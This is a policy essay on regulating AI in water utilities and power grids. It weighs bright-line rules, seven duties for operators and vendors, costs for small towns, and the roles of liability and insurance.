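*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) does make that distinction. It calls for regulators to set "bright-line criteria" based on how critical the controlled system is and whether the AI is generative, which in a plant mostly means a language model. The briefing comes from a group of equipment suppliers at the International Society of Automation, including ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric, and builds on research by Tim Roxey, a former security chief at NERC. The society hasn't adopted the briefing as an official position.

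| Criticality of the controlled system | Example on the grid | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | High-impact systems under CIP | Guides staff; a person decides | May act by itself |
| Middle | Medium-impact systems | Informs staff; a person decides | May act by itself |
| Lowest | Low-impact systems | May take limited actions by itself | May act by itself |

The suppliers draw their line below the highest tier, but they also leave decisions in the middle tier to a person, so in effect generative AI could act alone only in the lowest tier. An inspector can check compliance with such a rule without understanding the model. The proposal also carries some weight because the companies would be limiting products they sell.

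The reasoning behind it is weaker. The suppliers trust machine learning because it can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, while a language model's answers vary. But a deterministic neural network can still give the same wrong answer every time, and nobody can test it on every combination of readings.

In one of the briefing's own fictional cases, a forecasting model gets the available power wrong, an AI assistant uses the forecast to recommend a limit for a vehicle-charging station, and a staff member sets it. The power line feeding the station overloads and disconnects. The bright line would have allowed all of this, because conventional machine learning made the error and a person approved the setting. The investigators in the story conclude that software checks against live SCADA data could have prevented the failure.

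A rule based only on technique would therefore permit some dangerous arrangements and forbid some fairly safe ones, such as a pump agent whose worst mistakes a guard can stop.

### Duties for vendors and model developers

Only the vendor and the developer can see a fault across many customers, and only they can repair it. The suppliers' briefing adds that sector regulators can usually bind only the owners and operators of infrastructure, even though the same suppliers sell to sectors with and without a regulator. A duty on the vendor would protect small waterworks as well as large grid operators.

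The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argues that existing rules and policies don't adequately manage risks across the AI sector, and proposes designating the sector itself as critical infrastructure. Designation would mainly improve coordination between companies and the government, so it wouldn't by itself oblige a developer to warn a waterworks about bad dosing advice.

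Vendors can't do everything, because they don't run the plant. The pump agent's vendor doesn't know that the utility has installed a bigger inlet pump, and it can't keep the night shift in practice. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people, still lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as something to clarify. It makes more sense to assign each duty separately, to whoever has the knowledge to carry it out.

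### Seven candidate duties

The costs below are rough estimates for the pump agent, which needs the most work of the three components. They assume that the utility runs the pumps by hand on ten days a year and that the agent otherwise saves €60,000 a year in electricity.

| Duty | Harm it prevents | Who can best bear it | Yearly cost to the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI components | Staff don't know which equipment depends on a faulty model | Operator, with details from the vendor | 1 working day |
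| Regularly exercised fallback | An AI outage becomes a water outage | Operator | 10 days, plus €1,640 in lost savings |
| No safety decisions by language models | A fabricated or planted instruction injures someone | Operator, with design changes by the vendor | Little if a guard exists; otherwise the price of one, or staff time |
| Approval of model changes | An untested version runs the pumps | Vendor tests, operator approves | 15 days |
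| Records that allow reconstruction | Nobody finds the cause, so the failure recurs | Whoever runs the model | 1 day |
| Reports of malfunctions and near misses | The same fault hits the next utility | Operator notices, vendor investigates | 3 days |
| Independent assessment of AI that can act | Vendor and operator overlook the same danger | Vendor, with a check at each site | 5 days, plus a fee |

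### Inventory and fallback

An inventory of AI systems costs little money, and the other duties depend on it. But a utility may not know about all the AI it uses, because vendors add AI features to existing products, sometimes in an ordinary update. The law should therefore require vendors to disclose these features, and require operators to record what they learn and ask when they are unsure. The inventory will never be complete, but even a partial one helps staff find the affected equipment when a vendor announces a fault.

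There is a stronger case for requiring operators to practise falling back to human control than for only requiring a written plan. CyberScoop reports that many power and water operators are already losing skilled workers to retirement. *Proving Human Fallback Before AI Runs the System*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that outages could become longer and harder to manage if organisations don't test whether people can take over. Workers may also have little time to relearn the job, since losing some essential systems, such as water or healthcare, could contribute to deaths within 48 hours, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations* (2026).

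None of these sources measures how quickly plant staff lose manual skills, so it is unclear whether two exercises a year are enough. If each of five shifts does two exercises a year, the utility runs by hand on ten days a year.

Switching off a working system creates a risk of its own, but the utility can limit that risk by choosing a mild weekday, with extra staff present and the agent ready to resume. A fallback that fails under those conditions would also have failed on a night in August, when fewer people would have been there to deal with it.

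### Safety decisions and model changes

CISA and its co-authors already advise against letting language models make safety decisions, but a binding ban needs a clearer test. A workable test would let a language model's output affect equipment that could injure people only if a guard limits the result, or if a person has the time and an independent measurement to check it.

The dosing adviser would pass at a waterworks that measures the chlorine in its treated water and could stop a bad dose before it reaches the town. It would fail where staff enter the recommended dose without checking it. The pump agent would pass for tank overflows, because the guard determines whether a tank overflows.

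A ban on a particular technique may become outdated, since language models improve quickly and a poor neural network can be more dangerous than a good language model. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, so legislators could give the ban an expiry date, or exempt products that pass a functional safety assessment once standards bodies have worked out how to assess language models.

Requiring approval for model changes raises the opposite worry, that caution will delay useful fixes. Approving retraining plans in advance avoids much of this delay, and an emergency procedure can cover urgent security flaws. Each new version of the pump agent that the utility wants to install still needs a full review, so this duty takes more working days than any other in the table.

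The utility can't approve a change to the hosted dosing adviser that it doesn't know about, so the duty has to begin with the vendor. The vendor should announce the change and keep the old version available until customers have tested the new one. If it can't get the same commitments from its model developer, it should tell customers before the sale.

### Records and reports

Storage is cheap, so most operators have little reason to object to keeping records. Plant staff may have a better reason, because a log that compares the dose the adviser recommended with the dose a person entered also shows who departed from the advice, and a manager could use it to discipline them. Staff might then copy the adviser's number to avoid questions, which would defeat the purpose of having them check it. Rules can prevent this by limiting named records to investigations and removing names for routine checks.

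Operators should have to report a malfunction that involves no attacker only if, without intervention, it would probably have hurt someone, damaged property or interrupted the supply. The wrong chlorine dose qualifies, and so does a command from the pump agent that would have flooded a street if the guard had not blocked it. If utilities had to report every error, 300 of them would send in almost 158,000 false alarms a year from the burst detector alone, or 526 each at the rate assumed earlier.

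Operators will fear that such reports give regulators and plaintiffs evidence against them. Sending a short report to the vendor and to a body that can't impose fines, as in the aviation scheme, would ease much of that fear. The official definition of an incident is already broadening, since NIST's workshop report counts harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as incidents, along with attacks.

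### Independent assessment

An outside assessor would review an AI system before it is allowed to act on the industrial process, and again after any major change. One objection is that nobody can certify the language model inside an agent that controls pumps, so the operator would pay for a meaningless certificate.

The assessor doesn't have to certify the model, though. Engineers faced a similar problem from the 1990s on, when software began to replace analogue circuits in nuclear plants. The programs were too long to prove mathematically that they would do only what their designers intended. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* recounts that, for certain systems whose failure would have extremely serious consequences, engineers put the digital controllers inside a simple logic device that they could test completely. An assessor of the pump agent could likewise focus on the guard, the PLC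 limits and the fallback, and on whether the hazard analysis missed anything.

The cost depends heavily on who commissions the work. Suppose a full assessment costs €150,000 and 40 utilities use the agent. If each utility commissioned its own, they would pay €6 million in total. If the vendor paid for one assessment and each utility added a €5,000 site check, the total would be €350,000 (150,000 + 40 × 5,000), or €8,750 per utility. The vendor would presumably raise its price to cover the assessment, but the utilities would still save about 94%.

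An assessor paid by the vendor may be lenient. Giving customers and regulators the full assessment would help, as would holding careless assessors liable. A shortage of people who understand both AI and industrial control systems is harder to fix, which is another reason to require assessment only for AI that can act.

### Grading the duties by component

Applying all seven duties equally would be wasteful. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose four modes of oversight and match them to the complexity of the task, the risk and the severity of the consequences. Sledjeski, in *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, also starts from the idea that Congress would have to set priorities if it decided to regulate. For the water utility, a graded set might look like this:

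| Duty | Pressure model | Dosing adviser | Pump agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fallback | Yearly test of the ordinary alarms | Regular dosing without the adviser | Each shift runs the pumps by hand twice a year |
| Language-model ban | Doesn't apply | No direct control; independent chlorine check | Only within guard and PLC limits |
| Model changes | Retraining under a plan approved in advance | Notice from the vendor, then test questions | Full review of each new version |
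| Records | Alerts and model version | Recommended and entered doses | Everything it read and every command |
| Reports | Missed bursts that caused or nearly caused harm | Dangerous advice, including advice staff rejected | Harmful commands, including blocked ones |
| Independent assessment | No | Only if the plant has no independent chlorine check | Yes |

The dosing adviser doesn't control equipment, but the utility has heavier duties for it than that would suggest, because a mistake can make people ill. The utility's duties for the pressure model are relatively light as long as the old alarms work. If the utility removed those alarms, the model would become the only protection against an undetected burst and would need an assessment as well.

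### What small utilities can afford

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, more than 90% of them serve 10,000 people or fewer, and roughly 80% serve 3,300 or fewer. The fictional utility, with 80,000 customers, is large by comparison.

A second utility, with 3,000 customers, shows the difference in resources. The staff numbers and budgets here are illustrative, and a working day costs €400.

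| | Town of 80,000 | Town of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 | 3 |
| Yearly budget | €16 million | €600,000 |
| Share of staff time for 35 days of duties | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| First-year cost of the duties, with assessment | About €24,400 | About €22,800 |
| Share of budget | 0.15% | 3.8% |
| Yearly savings from the pump agent | €60,000 | €2,250 |

These duties cost almost as much in a small town as in a large one, because reviewing a model takes about as long for three pumps as for thirty, but the pump agent saves a small town less. If the small utility had to meet these duties, it would lose about €20,000 in its first year of using the agent, so it wouldn't buy one.

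That is probably the right result for AI that controls pumps. The small utility can use the agent as an adviser, give up some or all of the €2,250, and avoid most of the work. It would be a bad result for leak detection, where the danger is small and a utility with three employees could use the help, so lighter duties for read-only models matter most in small towns.

For small water systems, it would be better to keep the physical protections and reduce the paperwork than to grant a full exemption. An exemption would be simpler, but too little chlorine makes people ill in a town of 3,000 too. The vendor could supply a completed inventory entry, a standard change plan and a tested set of limits. American rural water associations already send travelling experts, known as circuit riders, to help small systems with technical problems. With some training, circuit riders could run the fallback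 exercise and the site check for a whole region.

### Deterring AI or driving it out of sight

Heavy duties can discourage operators from adopting useful tools, but a lack of rules may also do so. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* says that missing regulatory guidance makes companies hesitate to invest. The briefing gives no figures for this, and suppliers have an interest in rules that approve their products. Still, a cautious utility would plausibly rather buy a tool its regulator has clearly allowed.

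Strict rules can also lead employees to use AI without the operator's knowledge. If an official AI dosing adviser requires weeks of paperwork, staff may type the readings into a chatbot on their phones instead. The utility then has no log or test questions, and doesn't know which model gave the advice. Operators should be able to reduce this by approving low-risk tools quickly and not punishing employees who disclose the ones they already use.

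Operators may also avoid a rule by classifying their assets as outside its scope. Under the early CIP standards, power companies decided for themselves which of their assets were critical. In April 2009 NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry that only 29% of generation owners and operators had identified at least one. Some of the rest surely had no critical assets, so the figure doesn't prove evasion, but NERC later replaced the companies' own methods with fixed criteria. Duties would be harder to avoid if they depended on whether an AI component can send commands rather than on whether the operator considers it important.

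### Liability and insurance

A utility or vendor that has to pay for a flood has a reason to prevent one, even without a detailed rule. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive strengthens this incentive for vendors by treating software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or damage to private property can claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence. A court may presume the defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, which should help claimants when a model is opaque. Only individuals can claim, so the utility couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of its own burst main.

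In the United States, liability could push operators to follow voluntary guidance. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may use NIST's Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for diligence. A utility that ignored the profile might then have to explain why in court. But many waterworks belong to cities, which often have partial immunity from lawsuits.

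Insurance can turn a rare loss into a yearly premium. Suppose an overflow would cost €500,000, and a guard reduces its yearly probability from 2% to 0.2%. The expected loss drops from €10,000 to €1,000 a year, so an insurer could charge a utility up to €9,000 less per year for installing the guard. For property damage, such a discount might work as well as a legal duty.

This depends on the insurer knowing the probabilities, and there are hardly any recorded failures of AI in plants to estimate them from. Some insurers may prefer not to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. A utility should check for such an exclusion before relying on its policy.

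Liability is also a poor substitute for reporting. A utility whose staff catch a wrong chlorine dose has no loss to claim, and other towns get most of the benefit of its report. Unless reporting is mandatory or a voluntary scheme makes it very easy, the utility will tend to report too little. Insurers could help by collecting malfunction reports from all their customers, but they might keep the results to themselves.

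### Evidence and values

The experiments on misled detectors and unreliable explanations, and Denmark's experience with its reporting law, provide reasonable support for these duties. There is much less evidence about the burden on operators. The costs given here are estimates, and nobody seems to have measured how many utilities would give up useful AI because of stricter rules.

Other choices would remain even with perfect data. Two are questions of fairness: whether a town of 3,000 deserves the same protection as a city, at a higher cost per person, and whether a utility should spend three days a year on reports that mostly help its neighbours. Requiring an independent assessment before any pump agent has caused a serious flood reflects a preference for caution. A regulator who cared more about low water bills could reasonably drop the assessment where only property is at risk. Removing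 the guard would be much harder to justify, because the guard costs little compared with the damage it prevents and works even if everyone has misjudged the model.
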